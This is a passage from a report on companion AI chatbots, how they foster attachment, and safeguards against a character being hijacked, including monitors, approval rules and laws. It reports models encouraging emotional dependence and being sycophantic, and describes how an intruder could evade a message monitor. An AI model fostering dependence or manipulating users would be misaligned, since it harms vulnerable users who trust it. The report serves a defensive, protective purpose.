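
Kirk and colleagues had the AI try to influence people every week, for example in conversations about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. They are saving those results for a separate paper. The donations could provide the most direct evidence yet on whether a change that weakens attachment also reduces compliance, but giving a few pounds to charity is harmless, and the study never tested a harmful request.

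### Fewer human-like cues

An operator could also remove the features that make a chatbot seem human, such as a name, a face or casual language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which people who found a companion AI more human-like were more attached to it. That doesn't show that the features caused the attachment, because people may start to see a companion as more human-like once they are fond of it.

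In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested such features on 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like chatbot had a name such as Alex and a picture of a person, replied at varying speeds, used slang and showed empathy. The least human-like one had a picture of a robot and kept to the facts.

People rated the first chatbot as more human-like, by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but overall they didn't trust it more. The researchers also measured trust with a game played for real money, in which players can gain by entrusting money to a partner but risk losing it. They found no general increase there either. The same design could raise trust in one country and lower it in another.

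Each person had only one conversation, so the experiment provides little evidence about trust built up over months. It does suggest that a company can't rely on a robot's face to make people cautious. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI. People in a related survey by the same researchers also knew this, but 75% still rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious after about four minutes.

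Removing human-like features may even lead people to confide more. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes that such features sometimes reduce self-disclosure to counselling chatbots, perhaps because people will tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a person. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, however, warm models slightly increased self-disclosure. An operator that removes a character's name and face therefore shouldn't assume it will have fewer user secrets to protect.

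### Reminders that the character is a machine

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI is easier than retraining a model, and some laws now require it. Reminders are most useful to people who don't know, like Bue when he set out to meet Big sis Billie. But most companion AI users already know. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that knowing doesn't prevent attachment and may even encourage it. People often confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it.

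Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders can hurt. If a chatbot is the only thing that makes someone feel less alone, a message saying it isn't a person may make them lonelier. One woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues said, "I feel sad that I'm talking to an AI," because she felt she had nobody else to turn to. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that in the most extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They suggest the risk is smaller when the conversation is less emotional.

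Michigan State University (2026) reports on an opinion paper that calls for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. *CompanionSim* (2026) cites evaluations in which standard disclaimers often had little effect in real use, but in its own US sample, disclaimers made people like the chatbot less and trust its competence less. If attached users reacted the same way, a reminder might make them more careful even if they stayed attached. That would help against a hijacker, who needs users' trust more than their affection.

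Still, users learn very little about a hijacking from a reminder that the character is a machine, because that is true both before and after the hijacking. They need to know that someone else now controls the character.

### Limits on use

A trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) seems at first to contradict the one by Kirk and colleagues. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

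An early version of the paper reported that these conditions affected loneliness and emotional dependence, but the revised version reported no significant effects.

The two trials may have produced different results for several reasons. With nine groups of about 109 people each, the OpenAI and MIT trial could easily have missed small effects. Its neutral and engaging voices may also have differed less than a model steered to be warm and one steered to be cold. Few participants were attached in the first place. After a week, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a less engaging design had little dependence to reduce.

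Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, including greater dependence, whichever version they used. This doesn't show that a daily limit would help, because dependent people may use a chatbot more, and the trial set a minimum time but no maximum. People who trusted ChatGPT more, or found it more socially attractive, were also more dependent on it, and a limit might not change either feeling.

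A time limit could still reduce the harm from a hijacking without weakening anyone's attachment. An intruder would have less time to influence someone who spends half an hour a day with a character than someone who spends five hours. But the user would also have less time to notice that the character had begun to behave strangely.

### Warm models make more mistakes

A colder persona may be worth having even if it does nothing to stop hijackers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to give warmer replies, then asked them questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm versions' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. The warm models were also more likely to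 agree with false beliefs, such as London being the capital of France.

The researchers also trained two of the models to be cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the warm style, not just the extra training, seems to have caused most of the mistakes. Warm and original models refused harmful requests about equally often, which suggests that the extra training had not damaged the warm models' safeguards in general.

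Users may not notice such mistakes. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found warm and cold models equally helpful, although warmth made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Its average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a warmth setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, but the month-long trial used only less extreme settings.

A warm companion that gives bad advice to sad people every day could do more total harm than a rare hijacking. A company could reduce this harm by making the persona colder. But an intruder who controlled the model's instructions could make it warm again, since Ibrahim and colleagues found similar, though weaker and less consistent, effects when they made two of the models warm through instructions alone.

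### Models that encourage a bond

Companies can also choose a model that does less to encourage attachment. Kaffee and colleagues tested single replies to 368 prompts, such as one from a user who said that only the AI understood her. Every model they tested reinforced companionship more often than it set boundaries.

In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond as a user becomes more insistent. They ran 800 simulated conversations of up to 12 turns with eight chatbots that were free to use in April 2026. An AI played the user, for example a recently widowed retiree who began with small talk. In most conversations, the simulated user then increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, a loved one or a replacement for other people. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0 (setting a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the user).

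The main judge gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest average score for encouraging the user, 0.14, and an older version of xAI's Grok the highest, 0.99. A newer Grok model told one simulated user, "Yes, come to me first." Models from the same company usually had similar scores even when they differed in size, which suggests that a company's training choices matter more than model size. A persona might therefore become more or less inviting when its operator switches to another company's model, even if its name and face stay the same.

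The size of the gap is uncertain. The highest average was about seven times the lowest according to the main judge, a Claude model, but only 2.4 times according to the other, an OpenAI model. The main judge could have favoured other Claude models, though both judges ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order. No human checked the scores. Because the users were simulated, the benchmark can't show whether real people would become less attached to a model with a low score.

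### Do less attached people comply less?

There is fairly strong evidence that a colder persona weakens attachment, though most of it comes from one large trial that relied mainly on people's own ratings. The effect is modest, and smaller changes, such as a new voice or a reminder, may not produce it. Evidence that weaker attachment reduces compliance is poor.

The measure of reliance used by Kirk and colleagues comes closest. One of its two questions asked whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. Warm models raised reliance by 2.71 points, or about 6% of the average score. If compliance with a hijacker changed in the same proportion, a colder persona would reduce the 5% compliance rate we invented for the earlier harm model to about 4.7%. But following a tip about sleep is very different from sending money, and the two might not change together at all.

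The donation experiment by Genç and colleagues is no more helpful, because it found only a correlation between trust in the chatbot and larger donations.

An unfamiliar chatbot can also persuade people to give away real money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people talked to either a professional fundraiser or Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to use information about what a donation would achieve. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average. The sums were tiny and the cause was good, but the result suggests that a hijacker with convincing facts could still persuade users who have no attachment to the character.

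Attachment may still matter a lot for a few people. Only 4% of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial used AI daily for companionship or emotional support before it began. If a small group of devoted users is much more likely than others to obey a companion, a trial of the general population could show a small average effect and miss most of the danger. A better test would recruit long-term companion users, though assigning them a colder character without upsetting them would be harder.

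### What users would lose

Most people may lose little by using a colder AI. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over time. After a month, the two groups did not differ in emotional or social health. People also got used to the cold models. The warm models were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

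Average results can hide the effects on people who need comfort most. One Character.AI user quoted in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) wrote that using it "got me through a really dark time". Singh and colleagues mention a study in which some Replika users said the chatbot stopped their suicidal thoughts, though other researchers have added important caveats. Even if only a few such accounts are accurate, losing that comfort could be serious for those people.

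Some people might also become less willing to seek help. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* describes app reviewers who told a chatbot things they found hard to tell anyone else, and for many this was an effective first step. One reviewer could check in 20 times a day without feeling like a burden to friends or family. A strict daily limit would prevent this. A cooler tone might do less damage, since some users found it reassuring that the chatbot was logical and not emotional.

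Users who dislike a colder character may move to a less careful company. The trial by Kirk and colleagues can't show how many would, because the researchers paid people to keep taking part. Outside a trial, someone who misses a warm companion can easily find another, since even free chatbots differ widely in how much they encourage a bond. If she chose a site like Muah.ai, where a hacker stole users' prompts, a change meant to protect her would leave her secrets less safe.

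A company could instead keep its persona warm but stop it from pressuring users to stay. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, recommends warm replies that are honest about the AI's non-human nature. It also advises companies to let conversations end naturally, let users delete memories, and prevent the AI from showing jealousy or distress when someone leaves. Users would probably lose less comfort this way than with a cold persona. They might also find it easier to recognise an intruder, because a sudden plea not to leave would be out of character.

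People who are already attached are the hardest to protect without hurting. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) warns that suddenly removing a companion's affectionate behaviour can cause profound distress, as many Replika users found in 2023. A cold manner can also make an ending worse. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. They had talked to it for only a month and had never used a warmer version.

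A company could give only new users a colder character, the compromise Luka eventually adopted with Replika. This would spare existing users the distress, but it would leave the most attached among them as exposed to a hijacker as before.

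## Rules and safeguards that do not depend on weaker attachment

A company can also keep its character as warm as users like and try to make takeovers rarer, shorter or less profitable. Hardly anyone has tested such safeguards on AI characters, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary account security and past hijackings.

### Making takeovers rarer

A weak login probably helped the SEC's hijacker. In July 2023, staff had trouble getting into the agency's X account and asked X to switch off its second login step, which they switched back on only after the hijacking in January 2024. Google reported in 2019 that, in the attacks it studied, a code sent by text message blocked 76% of targeted takeover attempts, and a prompt on the owner's phone blocked 90%.

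A login code sent by text message might not have protected the SEC's account, since the intruder had taken over the phone number. A physical security key that staff plug into a computer doesn't depend on the number. But no login method can protect an account if the platform gives an outsider control of it, as Meta's AI chatbot did with Instagram profiles.

Login requirements don't stop a rogue employee who already has access. Two-person approval means that a change to a character's instructions takes effect only after a second employee agrees to it. xAI said that whoever changed Grok's instructions in May 2025 bypassed its existing review process. The software that publishes the instructions should therefore reject any change that a second employee hasn't approved. That employee also needs to see how the character behaves with the change, because an instruction that looks harmless can still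 cause harmful behavior.

In the simple model of harm, halving the yearly chance of compromise reduces harm as much as halving compliance does. But users would never notice that a second approval was required, whereas they might notice a colder character.

### Making takeovers shorter

A company can monitor a character's messages for anything out of character. General moderation tools may not help much, since the ones Gressel and colleagues tested on friendly conversations raised only false alarms. A better monitor would compare each message with the character's past messages.

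Even a good monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose that each of the invented companion's 50,000 users receives 40 replies a day, and the monitor wrongly flags one ordinary reply in 1,000. That makes 2,000 false alarms a day, too many for a small team to read. If the false alarms were independent of one another, the daily total would usually stay between about 1,910 and 2,090. A change in the total would therefore quickly reveal an intruder who changed every character, but not one who sent a single careful request to each of 50 chosen users.

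Staff who suspect a takeover need a way to silence the character that works even when the intruder controls its account. This requires a separate system with separate logins. They also need a second account for public warnings, as when the SEC's staff used the chair's account. Elmo's account was hijacked on a Sunday, so a company should also rehearse at a weekend, when the one person who knows the procedure may be unavailable.

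According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), China now requires some providers to act if they discover major safety risks in their services, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service. But someone who relies on a companion every evening may panic when it stops answering. The company could at least post a fixed message telling users that the suspension is deliberate and when to expect the next update.

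### Requests the character never makes

A company could publish a short promise that its character will never ask for money or passwords, or invite anyone to continue in another app. Users who no longer question what the character tells them would then only have to watch for those requests, not judge whether the voice sounded right.

If the promise exists only in the model's instructions, an intruder who edits the instructions can delete it. A separate program with its own logins should check each message before it reaches the user and hold back any that contain payment details, unknown links or requests for passwords. An intruder would then have to break into both systems to get such a message through.

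The list of forbidden requests will always have gaps. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, chatbots collected personal details through ordinary conversation. "What was your first pet called?" is a friendly question, but many websites also use it to check a customer's identity. A program enforcing the list would also block some harmless requests, such as a pirate character's demand for gold in a game. Publishing the list could make a harmful request seem legitimate because it isn't on the list.

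A California statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), will require some of these safeguards for children from July 2027. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from asking a child for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, or from encouraging the child to hide that they use it. A request for a parent's card number that doesn't mention the relationship might not fall under the rule on gifts and purchases, but operators must also assess the risk of financial harm.

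It is unknown whether such a promise would reduce compliance. Banks have long told customers they will never ask for a PIN, but some customers still give theirs to fraudsters. A company could test this by showing the promise to a random half of its users and later sending everyone a harmless request that breaks the promise.

### Leaving less to steal or sell

An intruder can't read data that a company hasn't kept. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that many users would hardly miss a character's memory.

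Switching off a character's memory doesn't delete the chats. Under SB 1119, the use of past conversations in new ones will be off by default for children. But the bill expressly lets operators store old conversations for users aged 16 or 17 to reopen, as long as the operators don't build lasting profiles from them. A thief who got into the database could still read those conversations.

Safety rules can also require companies to keep the most sensitive chats. If an operator knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with a chatbot, SB 1119 requires it to preserve the relevant records for at least three years. The family may need these records in court, but an extortionist would want them too, so they need better protection than ordinary chats.

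Before a sale, a company could let each user download a copy of their chats and then delete its own. This would protect users' secrets from the buyer without destroying the only record of a relationship they valued, but it wouldn't remove what the models have learned from the chats. Jones describes orders that address this problem from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 2022 the FTC required WW International and its Kurbo programme to destroy specified data about children, along with any models built from personal information collected from those under 13. The states have asked the judge in the Character.AI case to exclude both sensitive data and the models trained on it. That would protect users more thoroughly, but it might leave the buyer with no working characters.

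### Telling users after a compromise

Users need to know when someone else was speaking, what the false messages said, what the intruder could read and what to do next. In a private chat, the company can mark the false messages where they appear, so a user who followed one can see which it was. The company should send corrections to everyone who received the messages, because experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a false story can still influence people weeks later.

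Some users will read a message from the character but ignore an email from a company they already blame, so the character seems well placed to tell users about an intrusion. However, the intruder has just posed as the character and could do so again to announce that everything is safe. A language model may also invent an explanation, as aixbt's conflicting account of its theft suggests. If the character sounds ashamed or frightened, users may comfort it instead of changing their passwords.

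It is probably safer for the company to write the notice in its own name, email it and show it on a plain screen in the app. The character could give one fixed sentence pointing to it. Sesame Workshop did something similar when it published its own statement on Elmo's account. There seems to be no experiment comparing notices from the company with notices from the character.

A notice also has to be readable. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which told Character.AI users about the company's planned auction, consists of a few introductory lines followed by a court document that begins "PLEASE TAKE NOTICE". The estimated reading time on the page is nine minutes. The court had approved the document's form, but the company could have started the page with a summary that a worried 19-year-old would read to the end.

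### Retiring a character

A company may retire the character after a serious compromise or when money runs out. In the Reddit posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed, people who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One user repeatedly fed old conversations into a chatbot to bring a companion back, expecting each time to lose her again, and called this an addiction. People who had chosen to end the relationship more often moved on.

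The researchers therefore recommend clear, final endings that users can start when they choose. The evidence for this is weak, because someone who chooses to leave may already have been ready to. But the recommendation does fit the uncertainty of a temporary shutdown, so a company that silences a character should say whether and when it will return.

To illustrate their advice, the researchers designed screens for a cloud-shaped companion. One invites the user to end the connection after they have made progress with people in their life, such as by reaching out to a friend. In another, the companion suggests that the connection has reached its natural end. The designs are meant for discussion and are not evidence that such an ending would help.

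Letting a character propose its own ending is also risky if someone else takes control of it. A hijacker could have it announce that it must leave forever unless the user pays. A plain notice from the company is less touching but harder to exploit this way.

Some users won't accept a character's retirement, however the company handles it. One told other Reddit users that a companion had started on GPT and was "now running in Kindroid", a companion app. People looking for a replacement are obvious targets for an impostor who claims to have rescued the character. After retiring a character, the company should keep the character's old accounts and names, since impersonators quickly took advantage when Clawdbot gave up its own. The company should also say on its website whether any official successor exists.

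### The law in December 2026

Four recent laws deal directly with companion AI. They mostly address attachment, self-harm and the protection of children.

| Law | In force | Rules on attachment | Rules on compromise | Rules on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Break reminders every three hours for users known to be minors | None | None |
| California SB 1119 | 1 January 2027, but most duties from 1 July 2027 | For children, no simulated romance, claims of emotion or encouragement of emotional reliance, and default time limits | None aimed at hijacking, but a risk assessment before major changes | For children, no sale of personal information and no memory by default |
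| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Reminders that the user isn't talking to a human | None | None |
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | No induced dependence or emotional manipulation, and reminders after two hours of continuous use | Security management and emergency response | Encryption, access controls, deletion by users and limits on sharing |

#### California

SB 243 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) requires operators to give notice that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

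Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It will limit children's chatbot use to one hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that SB 1119 replaces the earlier law's special rules for minors. As the statute is written, the old requirement for break reminders appears to lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before the new duties begin. Operators will have to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation.

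Under SB 1119, a child can sue over a financial loss only if the loss exceeds $1,000, so the hypothetical $700 loss in the harm model wouldn't qualify. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

#### New York

New York requires operators to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. They must do so at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours while the interaction continues (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The law also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

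Assemblymember Alex Bores said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that the reminders in New York's law should interrupt the process of becoming emotionally attached. The law therefore targets attachment, but the trials of reminders give little reason to expect much effect.

#### China

Five Chinese authorities issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, according to the translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to cover providers based outside China.

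The Measures come closest to covering every factor of harm, for adults as well as children. They forbid emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. If a provider detects that a user faces a major loss of property, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. That could stop a large payment to a hijacker, unless the hijacker has also disabled the alert. The provider also has to store the contact's details.

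#### Evidence of effect

There is still no evidence that any of these laws works. New York's has been in force for 13 months and China's for less than five, and no one seems to have published a comparison of users before and after either law took effect. Researchers could compare New Yorkers with users of the same app in states that don't require reminders, as long as the company hasn't introduced reminders everywhere.

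None of the three American laws specifically requires an operator to tell users that someone else has been speaking through a character. A general data-breach law may require notice if an intruder takes certain kinds of personal data, but it might not apply if the intruder only sends false messages.

### Privacy ombudsmen in bankruptcy sales

In a US bankruptcy, a consumer privacy ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge on selling customers' personal data. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing this data to outsiders, the company can sell it only if the sale complies with the policy, or if an ombudsman is appointed and the judge then approves the sale. A company can therefore argue that it doesn't need an ombudsman because its policy already allows the transfer.

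Character.AI made that argument, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, disagreed. According to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026), it called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted an ombudsman to consider minors' data, health data and anything else users would reasonably expect to stay private. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one.

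The court later ordered an appointment, and the US Trustee named Lucy L. Thomson on 18 November. Her task covers accounts, chats, AI-related assets and the running of the platform, according to North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). She had less than three weeks before the sale hearing to advise on millions of people's private conversations.

An ombudsman can still make a practical difference by proposing conditions for the judge to include in the order approving a sale. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the model contract Character.AI filed on 5 November contained none of the nine conditions on user data that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set. The protection would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the judge's order.

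One encouraging precedent is the bankrupt retailer RadioShack's 2015 sale of customer data, in which the buyer agreed to take far less than the company held. An ombudsman took part, but state attorneys general were also pressing for that result, so it is hard to say how much the ombudsman contributed.

The ombudsman only advises and normally has no role once the sale closes, so someone else has to notice if the new owner later starts to exploit users' confidences. A healthy company does not need a bankruptcy court's permission to sell itself, so the users of its companions would get no ombudsman.

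### When the operator exploits its own users

Most of the security measures above do little against a dishonest operator, because the operator controls them. Requiring approval from two employees does not stop both from approving a manipulative instruction, and the people who could silence the character work for the company that profits from it.

Monitoring has a further weakness. If a companion has always pleaded with users not to leave, a monitor that looks for unusual messages will treat the pleading as normal and would be more likely to flag a polite goodbye.

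The promise not to ask for money is also awkward for a company that sells subscriptions through its characters. The company could keep the promise by moving every offer to an ordinary payment screen. But if the characters' affectionate requests bring in a lot of revenue, the company has a strong reason not to make the promise.

External rules can do more. China's Measures require a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbid it from prolonging the conversation to keep them there. This seems to rule out the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. An inspector could check for violations much as the researchers did, by opening accounts, saying goodbye many times and counting the replies that pressure the user to stay.

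The penalties may not deter a large company. Unless another law sets a higher penalty, fines under the Measures are capped at about $30,000, even when a violation has endangered someone's life and caused harm. New York could fine a company that much for two days of violations. The Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which would cost a popular companion app far more.

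California's independent audits could reveal manipulation that a company hides from the public, but they concern only children. The first are due by 2029, and operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including most companies that specialise in companions, are exempt until 2032. An operator that excludes children avoids the audits and most of SB 1119's other duties.

Deleting chats protects users from both thieves and the company itself, if an outsider can verify the deletion. A manipulative operator would have little reason to delete chats voluntarily, and just as little reason to make its character colder. Against such an operator, weaker attachment would also have to come from the law or from users themselves.
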